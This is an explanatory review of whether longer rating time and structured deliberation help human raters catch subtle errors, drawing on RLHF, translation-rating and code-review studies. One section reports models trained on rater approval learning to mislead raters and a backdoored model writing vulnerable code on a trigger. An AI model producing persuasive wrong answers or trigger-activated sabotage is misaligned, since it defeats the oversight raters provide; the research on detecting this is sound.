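# How much longer rating time and structured deliberation improve detection of subtle errors

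## What raters do and how time can affect their accuracy

Human raters judge the outputs of AI systems. They might score an answer, mark its errors or choose the better of two answers, and AI companies use these judgments to evaluate and train their models. A subtle error is one that a competent rater tends to miss on a quick reading. Raters might catch such errors if they have more time, or if they have to follow a structured deliberation process, such as working through a checklist, writing down a reason, taking a second look or weighing opposing arguments. How much either approach helps depends on the task, and possibly on whether the error was accidental.

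Raters often work fast. In each of the two datasets behind *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), 21 evaluators judged 100 items apiece for helpfulness or harmlessness. They took just under a minute per item on average, with a median of 47 or 48 seconds. Longer material takes more time. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025), annotators took an average of 419 seconds (about seven minutes) to compare two long answers about a source document, and still agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.47, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). According to Popular Science's *Google's AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and 'scared'*, the people who checked answers from Bard, Google's early chatbot, sometimes had as little as three minutes.

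### How a rating becomes training

Developers usually use ratings to train a language model through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes the classic example, OpenAI's InstructGPT. About 40 contractors ranked sets of four to nine answers to the same prompt. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairwise comparisons. The developers then trained a second model, the reward model, to predict the rankings. It gives every answer a score, and the difference between two scores is the predicted log odds that a rater would prefer one answer to the other. The developers then adjusted the language model so that its answers earned higher scores, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting version.

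The reward model has access only to the raters' choices, not to whether the answers are correct. Suppose one answer is fluent but contains a subtle error, the other is clumsy but correct, and six raters in ten pick the fluent one. A reward model that fits those choices scores the fluent answer higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4. Training then rewards the language model for answers like the flawed one, which makes them more common.

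The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists the preference for fluent wrong answers among the common sources of error in rating data, along with the preference for long answers. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) describes how developers who want correct answers instead collect the judgments of people short of time, then optimize for an automatic imitation of those judgments that has the same weaknesses.

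Having several people rate the same item helps against carelessness, but less against errors that most of them miss. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) had three to five annotators compare each pair of answers and kept the three ratings that agreed most with one another. If four raters overlook an error and a fifth spots it, the fifth rating is discarded. Agreement rates don't reveal such errors either. InstructGPT's labelers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, but that figure doesn't measure how often they were right.

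### False approvals and false alarms

To measure a rater's accuracy, researchers need a gold label, the answer they treat as correct. Producing one often takes extra time. For the reading questions that Wen and colleagues used, it came from three to five people working without a time limit, and for the programming problems it came from an average of 34 tests per problem.

Some questions may have no gold label. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that people often make up a preference on the spot when asked for one. Removing the most inconsistent annotators flipped the majority verdict on whether content was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. More time can help a rater find the right answer only if one exists, so the cleanest evidence comes from questions with checkable answers.

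With a gold label in hand, a rater can go wrong in two ways. A false approval is a wrong output that the rater accepts (many papers call it a false positive). A false alarm is a correct output that the rater marks as wrong. Imagine a rater who judges 100 correct outputs and 100 wrong ones, then hears a stern warning about sloppy AI and judges 200 more:

| | Correct, accepted | Correct, rejected (false alarm) | Wrong, rejected | Wrong, accepted (false approval) | Accuracy |
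|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the warning | 80 | 20 | 60 | 40 | 70% |
| After the warning | 65 | 35 | 75 | 25 | 70% |

False approvals fell by more than a third because the rater became more inclined to reject outputs, not because the rater got better at telling right from wrong. If 180 of the 200 outputs had been correct, as they might be with a good model, the same shift would have cut accuracy from 78% to 66%.

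Bad News is an online game that teaches players the tricks of misinformation, and early evaluations found that players came to trust false headlines less. *Re-examining the bad news game* (Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2025) reviews later analyses that separate discrimination, the ability to tell true headlines from false ones, from general suspicion. In most of the experiments, players became more suspicious of all headlines, including true ones, with little or no gain in discrimination. Discrimination did clearly improve in an experiment in India. Seabrooke and colleagues repeated that experiment with 150 Indian participants, swapping which headlines came before the game and which came after, and the improvement disappeared.

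Advice from AI can produce a similar pattern. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) had 400 people answer hard logic questions and estimate the number of beans in a jar, first alone and then with advice from the model GPT-4o. Some saw a disclaimer with the advice, some saw its uncertain words highlighted, and some got guidance without a direct answer. These measures made people follow bad advice less, but usually made them follow good advice less too. The disclaimer did better, but only on the logic questions. So when an experiment reports that extra time or a checklist reduced false approvals, it is important to check whether false alarms increased.

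### The time-accuracy curve

Asking raters to choose between two answers, exactly one of which is right, mostly avoids this problem, because distrusting both answers doesn't help them pick the right one. It also gives accuracy a baseline of 50%, which is how often a rater would be right by guessing without reading anything.

From there, a simple curve describes what more time might buy. Until some moment t0 the rater has learned nothing useful and accuracy stays at 0.5. After that,

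A(t) = 0.5 + (L − 0.5)(1 − exp(−r(t − t0)))

where A(t) is accuracy after time t, L is the ceiling that this rater with these tools approaches however long the work goes on, and r is the speed of the approach.

The idea comes from the psychology of quick decisions. *The speed-accuracy tradeoff* (Heitz, 2014) traces the first evidence about choices to 1911, when Henmon asked people which of two lines was longer, sorted their answers by response time, and found that accuracy varied with time in an orderly way. The formula goes back to Wickelgren in 1977. *Bayesian adaptive method for estimating speed–accuracy tradeoff functions of multiple task conditions* (Baek and Park, 2023) still uses it for choices between two options.

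Take a rater with a ceiling of 0.90, a speed of 0.5 per minute and a t0 of a quarter of a minute. Accuracy is about 63% after one minute, 80% after three and 90% after ten. Each further minute adds only about 61% as much as the minute before it, so ten more minutes on top of the first ten would add about a third of a percentage point. Now change one number at a time:

| | 1 minute | 3 minutes | 10 minutes |
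|---|---|---|---|
| L = 0.90, r = 0.5 | 63% | 80% | 90% |
| Speed doubled (r = 1.0) | 71% | 87% | 90% |
| Ceiling raised (L = 0.95) | 64% | 84% | 95% |

A procedure that only helps raters reach their maximum accuracy sooner will help those who are rushed, but not those who take their time. If a procedure instead raises that maximum, the improvement barely shows after one minute, so an experimenter who tested it only on rushed raters could easily conclude that it was useless.

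Anything that gets the rater to the relevant evidence sooner, such as a search box or a highlighted passage, would change r. Heitz describes an experiment that gave people with high and low working memory the same very short deadlines on a visual task. On the harder trials, both groups started at chance and reached about the same maximum accuracy, but the low-memory group improved more slowly. Under a tight deadline, that group would have looked less able when it was only slower. Alcohol also slows this rise in accuracy, more so at higher doses.

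The ceiling, L, depends on what the rater knows and can check. Someone who can't read German will not find a mistranslation from German by rereading the English for an hour, though a dictionary would help. Structured deliberation could raise either r or L. A checklist might only improve the order of the search, which raises r, or it might point the rater to places they would never have looked, which raises L.

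The ceiling in the formula can also be below 0.5. Accuracy then falls over time, because the rater finds the wrong answer more convincing the longer they read. This is unlikely when the error is a typo, but quite possible when the wrong answer is argued persuasively.

Psychologists fitted this curve to decisions that take about a second or less, and applying it to judgments that last minutes is a guess. Real checking progresses less evenly, because a rater learns little while looking for the right page of a document and then a great deal on finding it. Still, the curve makes it easier to ask whether the raters' accuracy in any experiment was still rising with time or had already levelled off.

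### Time allowed, time taken and time assigned

Studies of rating use "time" to mean different things. Time allowed is a limit, and a rater may stop well short of it. If raters finish in 50 seconds, raising their limit from three minutes to ten will change nothing, and the null result is little evidence of what ten minutes of reading could do. Time taken is how long the rater spends before answering. Time assigned at random is an amount the experimenter sets by chance, so that raters with more time and raters with less are otherwise alike on average.

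The time a rater takes can be a misleading guide to whether extra time helps, because hard items take longer. Suppose a rater spends one minute on each easy item and gets 95% right, then spends five minutes on each hard item and gets 65% right. The slow answers are less accurate than the fast ones, but if the rater would have gotten only 55% of the hard items right after one minute, the extra four minutes helped. Raters also differ, so a fast answer may come from an expert who is right or a careless rater who is wrong.

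Longer response times often go with lower accuracy. *Fast and slow errors* (van Maanen, Katsimpokis and van Campen, 2018) describes the most typical pattern as an early rise in accuracy followed by a decline as response times increase. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2024) cites a study of clinical annotation in which people spent longer on the items where an AI had given them wrong advice, but still did worse on those items than on the rest. The wrong advice could explain the lower accuracy, so this result doesn't show that the extra time hurt them.

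Heitz illustrates this with invented data in which longer deadlines raised average accuracy from 50% to 70% to 90%. Within any single deadline, however, accuracy could fall, stay flat or rise with time taken, depending only on whether wrong answers were slower or faster than right ones.

Assigning the time solves this problem, but it requires some care. In their first experiment, Swaroop and colleagues had 159 people solve logic puzzles in five-minute blocks, some with a timer and some without. People who had worked with the timer behaved much the same after it was removed. In the second experiment, the researchers therefore kept each of 316 people in one condition throughout.

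The strictest method in psychology gives participants even less control over when they answer. *On the temporal dynamics of spatial stimulus-response transfer* describes how they must wait for a tone and then respond within 300 milliseconds. A conventional experiment of this kind uses six to eight delays with 100 trials at each, according to Baek and Park. At seven minutes a trial, eight delays would take one rater more than 90 hours, so complete curves of accuracy against time are unlikely for ratings of long answers.

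### Honest mistakes and outputs optimized to persuade

An honest mistake is an error that nobody selected or shaped to escape notice, such as a word that a translation program got wrong or a slip in a line of code. An output optimized to persuade was written or selected to win the rater's approval, or produced by a model trained to win it, whether or not the output is correct. These outputs differ in how strongly they are optimized, so it is a mistake to treat them all alike.

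Some experimenters pay people to make the best case for an assigned answer, which may be wrong. This is the least technologically advanced way to produce persuasive arguments, though its effect is not always the mildest.

Training on raters' approval makes the kinds of answers they like more common. If they like some kinds of wrong answers, those become more common too, even if no one intends it. Wen and colleagues, whose raters had three to ten minutes per item, call this unintended sophistry.

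Deliberately deceptive outputs come from models that someone has instructed or trained to mislead. In one well-known example, developers trained a model to write subtly vulnerable code whenever a certain trigger appeared in the prompt.

Results from one grade may not carry over to another. Researchers had found that a detector based on a model's internal activity could identify the bad code of a deliberately sabotaged model almost perfectly. When Wen and colleagues tried a similar detector on a model trained on approval, it did little better than guessing. These results are for automated detectors, but human raters could be just as uneven.

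Persuasive writing could make an error slower to find or prevent raters from finding it at all. More time may help when an answer is only padded and confident. But if the answer quotes selectively from a source the rater can't open, there may be nothing to find, and extra time would then be useless or even reduce accuracy. Training on raters' approval also tends to remove the errors they catch easily, leaving the harder ones. A fair test would use one set of questions and randomly assign both the kind of wrong answer and the time for judging it. Few experiments come close to this, so most of the evidence on time comes from mistakes that weren't designed to mislead.

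## Translation errors: from 34 seconds to six minutes per passage

Machine translation is a good field for studying the effect of rating time because raters mark individual errors instead of only giving an overall verdict, and researchers often record how long the raters take. The errors are also mostly unintentional.

### How raters mark a translation

The most detailed method in common use is Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM). The rater reads the source text next to the translation and highlights each error span, meaning a stretch of text that contains an error. The rater then labels each span with a category, such as mistranslation or grammar, and a severity, either major or minor. A formula calculates the final score from these labels, so raters don't choose it themselves. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (Almaghout, Federmann and Gao, 2026) gives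 the penalties as five points for a major error, one for a minor error and a tenth of a point for punctuation.

In *Error Span Annotation*, Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024) proposed a cheaper method, ESA, which drops the error categories. The rater marks major and minor error spans, then scores the whole passage from 0 to 100. In one of their examples of a subtle error, a system translated "entered" in "I've entered the burrata dimension" with the German verb for entering data. The German sentence looks normal, so a reader notices the mistake only by thinking about what the writer meant. In their English-to-German experiment, the typical rater spent 34 seconds on a passage with ESA and 49 seconds with MQM.

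### Three groups of raters

Popov, Negodin and colleagues (2025), in *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation*, thought those times were far too short for rating good translations, and had experts work without time pressure. They took 497 English passages, averaging roughly 35 words, from the 2024 edition of WMT, an annual translation contest. Each passage had eight Russian translations, one by a human and seven by top-rated systems, for a total of 3,976 translations.

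Thirteen professional linguists rated the translations with a new protocol called RATE. For each error, they chose one of eleven categories, graded its severity from 1 to 5 and wrote a comment. They then scored accuracy and fluency separately. A comparison group of in-house evaluators at the Russian technology company Yandex rated the same translations with ordinary ESA. The contest's own ESA ratings were a third set.

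| | Contest raters (ESA) | Yandex evaluators (ESA) | Linguists (RATE) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median minutes per translated passage | 0.57 | 2.46 | 6.31 |
| Errors marked per passage | 0.65 | 3.34 | 4.66 |
| Major errors | 0.22 | 1.68 | 1.74 |
| Minor errors | 0.43 | 1.66 | 2.59 |

The linguists' major and minor errors don't add up to 4.66 because another 0.33 marks per passage had the lowest severity, described in the instructions as negligible or arguable. Popov and colleagues count those marks as neither major nor minor.

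Dividing the extra errors by the extra minutes gives the return on each added minute:

| Errors marked per added minute | From 0.57 to 2.46 minutes | From 2.46 to 6.31 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| All errors | 1.42 | 0.34 |
| Major errors | 0.77 | 0.02 |
| Minor errors | 0.65 | 0.24 |

When rating time rose from two and a half minutes to six, raters found about three quarters fewer additional errors per extra minute than in the first step. At the new rate, finding one more major error would take over an hour of extra rating. Taken at face value, these results suggest that raters find almost all the major errors they will ever find within two and a half minutes, but are still finding minor errors at six. The second step raised the number of marks by 40%, but the average penalty under the MQM formula rose only from about 10.1 to 11.3 points.

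The linguists' ratings still separated the systems better. Popov and colleagues sorted the eight systems into clusters whose members don't differ significantly from one another. On the 0–100 scores, the contest ratings gave two clusters, one with seven of the eight systems, while the Yandex evaluators' ratings gave six and the linguists' gave seven. On MQM penalties, the contest ratings gave four clusters, the Yandex evaluators' gave five and the linguists' gave eight, so only the linguists' ratings separated every system from every other.

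Adding ordinary ratings didn't achieve the same thing. Popov and colleagues had Yandex's evaluators rate the whole set twice more, so that three people judged each translation. At 2.46 minutes per rating, that comes to about 7.4 minutes per translation, more than the linguists took. The averaged scores varied less but produced no additional clusters.

A finer ranking isn't necessarily more accurate, because raters who consistently dislike one system's style will reliably separate it from the others. The groups also disagreed about the winner on MQM penalties, with the human translation first in the contest ratings, Claude 3.5 first with Yandex's evaluators, and a system called Dubformer first with the linguists.

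### How much of the gain came from time

Nobody assigned the rating times, and the groups differed in many other ways. The linguists had degrees in translation or linguistics and substantial experience, and had passed an editing test and an interview. Yandex's evaluators were native Russian speakers with advanced English, but didn't need a degree or any translation experience. Both groups saw eight translations of a passage at once, whereas standard ESA shows one at a time. Popov and colleagues acknowledge that ideally the same raters would have used every protocol, but the team couldn't afford that. They suggest that the choice of raters may matter more than the protocol.

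Another problem with the first point on the curve is that it probably combines the marks from one set of raters with the time taken by another. Popov and colleagues do not break down its 34 seconds by type of text, as they do for the other groups, and the figure is identical to the one from the English-to-German experiment. The steep first step is therefore only a rough estimate.

Different raters can find very different numbers of errors in the same translations. Kocmi and colleagues compared four sets of marks on the same German translations, two made with ESA and two with MQM. In the ESA sets, a group of bilingual speakers marked an average of 0.45 errors per passage, while translators hired through a different vendor marked 1.00. The MQM sets averaged 0.53 and 3.37, a gap the researchers attribute mainly to who the raters were.

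Finding more errors can also lengthen rating time, because each error takes time to mark. The linguists had to categorize, grade and comment on every error they found. If that took half a minute per error, it would account for 2.3 of their 6.31 minutes, and the difference in reading time would be much smaller than the table suggests.

Other experiments show that the number of errors marked doesn't always rise with rating time. In *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* (2024), raters who started from an AI's suggested marks ended with 1.6 per passage, against 0.5 for those who started from nothing, and took 52 seconds instead of 58. Some of the extra marks may reflect anchoring on the AI's suggestions. In *Contrastive ESA* (2026), Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues had professional translators rate English-to-Japanese translations either singly or in groups. With three on the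 screen, time per passage fell from 77.8 to 53.7 seconds and marks fell from 1.9 to 1.5, but the gap between different raters' scores for the same translation also narrowed, from 20 points to 17.

### Real errors, false alarms and taste

Popov and colleagues had no gold list of errors, so nobody knows how many of the linguists' extra marks were correct. The human translation can't substitute for that list, because raters mark errors in human translations too. Kim, Park and Kim (2026) found in *REBEAL* that raters in earlier WMT contests had marked errors in 19% to 87% of human-translated passages, depending on the language pair and year.

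The linguists marked 65% of the spans that Yandex's evaluators had marked, counting even a single shared character as a match. They either missed many errors that the evaluators found or considered many of the evaluators' marks to be false alarms. Two of Yandex's own evaluators overlapped 59% of the time, so an expert who spent two and a half times as long was only slightly more likely than a colleague to confirm an evaluator's mark.

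The linguists covered 90% of the contest raters' marks, but that figure is inflated because the calculation treats a passage with no marks as fully covered. Passages averaged 0.65 marks, so at least a third of them must have had none.

Some of the extra marks are probably matters of taste. Almaghout and colleagues measured how well human raters' error spans matched on German and English translations, on a scale from 0 to 1. The score was 0.45 for major errors, 0.33 for minor ones and only 0.19 for awkward phrasing. Agreement on which passages had no errors was 0.10. The linguists marked fluency errors most often, a category that includes awkward phrasing and made up 1.96 of their 4.66 marks. A professional may well be right to mark a clumsy sentence that others accept, but a second professional often wouldn't mark it.

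There is also evidence that fast raters leave real errors unmarked. Kocmi and colleagues replaced part of some translations with random words, producing errors that any attentive reader should notice. ESA raters marked 56% of these errors, and MQM raters marked 76%. However, ESA raters scored the altered translation lower than the original 86% of the time, so they often noticed that something was wrong without marking it. Counting marks therefore understates how often fast raters notice errors.

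The apparent plateau in major errors is less certain than the overall slowdown. RATE has a middle severity between minor and major, which Popov and colleagues count as minor. The linguists marked 1.25 of these middle errors per passage, whereas an ESA rater would have had to label each one minor or major. If the linguists had called half of these errors major, they would have marked about 2.4 major errors per passage instead of 1.74, and the number of major errors found would still have been rising at six minutes.

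Yandex's evaluators may also have graded severity more harshly. About half of their marks were major, compared with 34% for the contest raters and 37% for the linguists. In all four of Kocmi and colleagues' sets of marks, the share was between 32% and 37%, however many errors the raters marked. If a third of the evaluators' marks had been major, they would have marked about 1.1 major errors per passage, and the number found would appear to be still rising at the linguists' 1.74. It is therefore fairly safe to say that raters found fewer additional errors with each added minute, but much less certain that they stop finding more major errors after two and a half minutes.

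Five of the six authors work for Yandex, whose translation system was among the eight. The rankings therefore call for caution, though the new ratings didn't obviously favor Yandex. On the 0–100 scores, it came fifth with the contest raters, fourth with its own evaluators and fifth with the linguists. It ranked higher on fluency (third) than on accuracy (sixth), and Popov and colleagues argue that existing methods give fluency too little weight. On their own combined measure, Yandex came fourth. The affiliation wouldn't explain why the linguists marked more errors overall.

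### A second look at the same translation

Studies of translators revising drafts come closer to isolating the effect of time and procedure. *Revising Translations* describes work by Künzli (2007) in which translators revised the same drafts, and those who spent the most time produced the best results. But the translators chose their own pace, so the slower ones may just have been more conscientious.

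*Empirical studies of revision* covers an experiment that varied the revision procedure. English-to-French revisers missed 890 needed corrections when they reread only the translation, and 727 when they compared it with the source, which takes longer. But they also introduced more errors with the slower method (113) than with the faster one (89).

*MQM Re-Annotation* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on what happens when the same person spends longer on the same translation. Professional translators with regular MQM experience rated news translations from Chinese to English and from English to German. Three raters first marked the errors in each document. One then revised their own marks, and the other two revised each other's. All three could delete, change or add marks, and nobody told them where the existing marks came from.

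| Share of the original marks | Own marks, Chinese–English | Own marks, English–German | Another rater's, Chinese–English | Another rater's, English–German |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted | 10.9% | 10.2% | 25.3% | 20.9% |
| Changed | 7.8% | 6.4% | 12.8% | 11.7% |
| Newly added | 30.1% | 41.0% | 59.2% | 54.6% |

Even raters revising their own work added three or four error marks for every one they deleted. This is good evidence that experienced raters leave errors unmarked on a first pass that they would mark on a second. A difference in skill can't explain the added marks, because the same person did both passes.

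The new marks don't seem to be merely personal taste either. Riley and colleagues compared marks from entirely separate raters. For English to German, the match between their marked spans rose from 0.32 to 0.39 on a scale from 0 to 1 when both sets of marks had been given a second look. Marking more text makes overlap more likely by chance, but the raters also agreed more often about which of two translations was better, or that they were equal (66% of the time, up from 57%). The gains for Chinese to English were smaller, and higher agreement doesn't guarantee that the marks are accurate.

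It is unclear whether a second look beats a longer first one, because Riley and colleagues don't report how long people took to revise human marks. If revision took as long as the original rating, doubling the time increased the number of a rater's own marks, net of deletions, by about 19% for Chinese to English and 31% for English to German. The increase from Yandex's evaluators to the linguists was in the same range, at about 28% per doubling of time, although the people and protocol also changed. A second look also lets raters remove their own false alarms, and they deleted about a tenth of their marks.

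Raters who start from existing marks may accept false ones, and Riley and colleagues tested this by planting errors. In one document per language pair, they picked words that none of the three original raters had marked, labeled them as major errors in a random category, and mixed them in with real marks. Raters should have deleted nearly all of them. On average, they left 12.8% unchanged for Chinese to English and 24.8% for English to German. A few raters accounted for much of this. The median rater kept 8.8% and 13.5%, respectively, but one English-to-German rater kept 78.8%. That rater would probably have done better to spend the time reading an unmarked text.

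## Code review and medical diagnosis: pace, session length and checklists

Since the 1970s, programmers have studied how well they check each other's work. In a code review, a developer reads a colleague's change to a program and marks the defects in it, much as a translation rater marks errors. Researchers usually measure its pace in lines of code per hour. At 400 lines an hour, a reviewer spends nine seconds on each line, compared with eighteen seconds at 200 lines an hour.

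### Lines per hour

The best-known figures come from a study at Cisco that the software company SmartBear completed in 2006. Over ten months, 50 developers reviewed every change to a conferencing product, in 2,500 reviews covering 3.2 million lines. SmartBear's reviewing tool logged the lines reviewed, hours spent and defects found. *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever*, SmartBear's summary on AgileConnection, recommends reviewing about 200 lines at once and never more than 400, at no more than 400 to 500 lines an hour. When a review covered more than 200 lines, defects found per line fell sharply. The blogger Conley quotes a passage from the full study in which reviewers slower than 400 lines an hour were better than average at finding defects. Above 450 lines an hour, defects found per line were below average in 87% of cases.

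Cisco's developers often exceeded limits like these. The average review covered 1,280 lines, which would take more than three hours at 400 lines an hour, though a few very large reviews may have raised the average.

Reviewers chose their own pace, so the figures don't prove that slowing down helps. SmartBear also reports that reviewers found around 15 defects an hour, exceeding this rate only in reviews of fewer than 150 lines. At 15 defects an hour, they would find 75 defects per thousand lines when reading 200 lines an hour, about 38 when reading 400 and 15 when reading 1,000. Doubling the time would therefore double the defects found, with no levelling off. But finding errors may have lengthened the reviews, as with the translation linguists, because the logged hours probably included time spent describing defects and discussing them with the author. If each defect took four minutes to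 describe and discuss, 15 would fill the hour, and the same pattern would appear even if careful reading made no difference.

SmartBear's data raised a similar question about the roughly 15% of reviews in which the author had added explanatory comments beforehand. Reviewers found almost no defects in these, either because the authors had caught their own mistakes while writing the comments or because the comments had made the reviewers less critical. SmartBear's team read 300 of these reviews, picked at random, and concluded that the first explanation was right. The summary doesn't describe a similar check on the fast reviews.

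SmartBear also had a commercial interest in the results. Its founder, Jason Cohen, told Dr. Dobb's that the reviewers used the company's own product, Code Collaborator. One of the study's conclusions is that lightweight reviews are effective and efficient, although every review in it was lightweight. The company had a less obvious interest in advising reviewers to read slowly.

Kemerer and Paulk (2009), in *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, addressed one alternative explanation, that slow reviewers are simply better developers. They analyzed two sets of programs, 371 and 246, from the Personal Software Process, a method in which developers log their own time and defects. After they accounted for each developer's ability and other features of the process, pace still predicted the share of defects that a review removed. At 200 lines an hour or less, developers found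 nearly two thirds of the defects in design reviews and more than half in code reviews.

This is better evidence for slowing down than the Cisco figures, but nobody assigned the pace here either, and some programs may have been both harder to read and harder to get right. *Quality Is Free, Personal Reviews Improve Software Quality at No Cost* (2016) explains that the developers were also checking their own work. Developers know what their code should do, but may repeat the misunderstanding that caused the error. Even at the recommended pace, they missed a large minority of the code defects.

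McCann, in *When Is It Cost Effective to Use Formal Software Inspections?*, gives a formula for the relationship. It comes from a project at the defense company Lockheed Martin, though the published numbers are simulations with the same characteristics as the confidential data. The share of defects found is

E = 1 − 0.00075R

where R is the pace in lines per hour of labor. For a change of 200 lines, this implies:

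| Time spent on 200 lines | Lines per hour | Share of defects found |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 800 | 40% |
| 30 minutes | 400 | 70% |
| 1 hour | 200 | 85% |
| 2 hours | 100 | 93% |
| 4 hours | 50 | 96% |

Each doubling of review time halves the share of defects missed. Going from 15 minutes to 30 raises the share found by 30 percentage points, while going from two hours to four raises it by less than four.

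McCann uses the formula to work out how long a review should take. Slow reading costs labor, while fast reading lets through more defects, which developers then have to fix later at greater expense. The cheapest pace is

R* = √(D / (0.00075 × T × I))

where D is the labor cost associated with each hour of preparation, T is the extra labor needed to fix a defect during testing instead of at inspection, and I is the number of defects per line. With McCann's figures (D = 4, T = 16 and I = 0.04), the answer is about 91 lines an hour. If fixing a missed defect takes 40 hours instead of 20, T rises to 36 and the best pace falls to about 61. In other words, when a miss becomes 2.25 times as expensive, it is worth reading 1.5 times as long. The same reasoning applies to rating AI outputs, where the right amount of time depends on how much harm a false approval would do.

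The formula is probably too optimistic about very slow reading, because it assumes that any reviewer who reads slowly enough will find every defect. It is also based only on defects that somebody eventually discovered, so it leaves out subtle errors that every reviewer and tester missed.

### Where the one-hour limit comes from

Many guides tell reviewers to stop after about an hour. In its summary, SmartBear reasons that if nobody should review more than 400 lines at once, or go faster than 400 lines an hour, a review should last no more than an hour. It adds that other studies agree, and that performance on any task requiring concentration starts to drop after 60 to 90 minutes.

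RhodeCode, another maker of programming tools, gives a more specific version in its advice page *Code Review*. According to the page, reviewers find defects at a fairly constant rate for 60 minutes. The total found then levels off sharply in checklist reviews and slightly later in other kinds of review, and nobody finds any more defects after 90 minutes. RhodeCode gives no source, but the details match an experiment in Dunsmore's doctoral thesis, *Investigating Effective Inspection of Object-Oriented Code* (2002).

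Dunsmore planted 14 defects in about 200 lines of code for an airline booking system and gave 69 third-year computer science students up to 90 minutes to find them. Each student had practiced one of three reading methods over the previous two weeks. One group had a checklist of questions about common defects. The "systematic" group wrote a short description of what each part of the code did. The "use-case" group traced a user's action, such as canceling a booking, through the program.

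| Average per student | Checklist | Systematic | Use-case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defects found, out of 14 | 7.3 | 6.2 | 5.7 |
| False alarms | 3.4 | 3.2 | 2.9 |
| Minutes taken | 72 | 77 | 82 |

The checklist group found the most defects and found them fastest, but the differences between groups were not statistically significant at the 5% level (p = 0.088).

Dunsmore ended the session at 90 minutes, so nobody could find a defect after that. Dunsmore mentions early finishing as a possible reason for the drop in defects found by the checklist group after an hour. Students in that group finished after 72 minutes on average, and the group's total would rise more slowly as they left, even if those still reading were finding defects as quickly as before. The use-case group, which took longest, showed no clear levelling off and may still have been finding defects when time ran out.

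The experiment also can't separate tiredness from running out of defects the student could find. Someone who has spent an hour on 200 lines has already found the easier defects, and would slow down even if fully alert. A researcher could tell the two apart by giving reviewers fresh code after an hour. The difference matters for people who rate AI outputs, because a rater who judges short answers all day gets new material every few minutes. That rater won't run out of errors to find but might still get tired, and Dunsmore's curve doesn't show when that would happen.

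Other evidence also points to uneven attention within a review. According to *A Roadmap on Modern Code Review* (2024), a survey of the research, reviewers comment disproportionately on the files they see first. They may get tired or stop reading once they feel they have done enough. Either way, rereading from the top for a second hour would do little to catch errors in the last files, so changing the order on a second pass seems sensible.

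### More reviewers instead of more time

Companies can also add time by adding people. *An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections* (Porter, Siy and colleagues, 1997) tested this on a live project at Lucent Technologies, where developers were building a compiler for telephone-switching software. Over 18 months, the researchers randomly assigned 88 inspections to have one, two or four reviewers and either one session or two, with a different team for each session. They chose the reviewers at random from a pool of 11 experienced developers.

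Teams of two found more defects per line than single reviewers, but neither a team of four nor two separate teams of two did better than one team of two. Splitting the same number of reviewers into two sessions made no difference.

These results are surprising because two more reviewers should have found more. Reviewers preparing for the meeting rarely found the same defects, and in the median inspection their findings did not overlap. Porter and colleagues suggest that larger teams rejected more suspected defects at the meeting, and that some of these may have been real. Chance could also have hidden a moderate benefit, since only 13 inspections had four reviewers. The finding about single reviewers is weaker still, because the team abandoned that arrangement after seven inspections.

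More time per reviewer may still help despite this result. The experiment set no limit on preparation time, and reviewers generally followed the company's rule of at most 300 lines over two hours, which is slower than the pace SmartBear recommends. They may already have had enough time that more would have improved their accuracy only slightly. The experiment does not show how people would perform with only a minute or two.

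Porter and colleagues' data also show that a count of marks can overstate the number of serious errors. After the code's authors had dealt with every issue raised at the meetings, the researchers classified 18% as true defects, 60% as matters of style or readability, and 22% as having needed no change. Of the issues that individual reviewers had listed before the meetings, only 13% were true defects. If the proportions were similar among the extra errors that Popov and colleagues' linguists marked in translations, most of those marks were not serious mistakes.

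Porter and Siy re-examined the inspections in *Understanding the Sources of Variation in Software Inspections* (1997) to find out why the results varied so much. Differences in reviewers, code authors and the code itself explained far more of the variation in defects found than team size or the number of sessions did. They concluded that better ways of detecting defects would help more than reorganizing the process.

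### Knowing what to look for

A checklist tells reviewers what sort of error to look for and gives them a procedure for looking. In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) ran an experiment that separates these two kinds of help. Their 150 participants, most of them professional developers, reviewed 160 lines of code for registering users on a website. The code contained two security flaws. It wrote the user's email address and unencrypted password to a log file if a database error occurred, and it protected passwords with MD5, a method experts have long considered insecure.

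The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups with different instructions. The first group's instructions did not mention security. The second group was asked to look for security flaws and given a definition of what that meant. The third group received the same request and a 22-item security checklist. The fourth group's checklist had only seven items, all relevant to the code they were reviewing.

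| Instructions | Found the password in the log | Found the use of MD5 |
|---|---|---|
| No mention of security | 1 of 33 (3%) | 7 of 33 (21%) |
| Look for security flaws | 19 of 41 (46%) | 25 of 41 (61%) |
| Same, with 22-item checklist | 16 of 35 (46%) | 20 of 35 (57%) |
| Same, with 7-item checklist | 19 of 41 (46%) | 28 of 41 (68%) |

Simply asking people to look for security flaws raised the detection rate across both flaws from 12% to 54%, making detection about four and a half times as likely. Braz and colleagues describe participants who received the request as eight times more likely to find a flaw, but that figure is a ratio of odds. The checklists added no benefit that the researchers could distinguish from chance, though with around 40 people in each group, they could have missed a real benefit of as much as 20 percentage points.

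Participants got credit only for identifying the specific flaw, so the improvement isn't just the general suspicion that the Bad News game produced in its players. Braz and colleagues accepted checklist answers as well as written comments as evidence that someone had found a flaw, which if anything favored the checklist groups. The main outcome was detection, so the results don't show whether participants who were looking for security flaws also raised more false alarms. A reviewer who concentrates on security might well miss other problems, such as an ordinary arithmetic error, but the study couldn't measure this because the researchers had removed other problems from the code.

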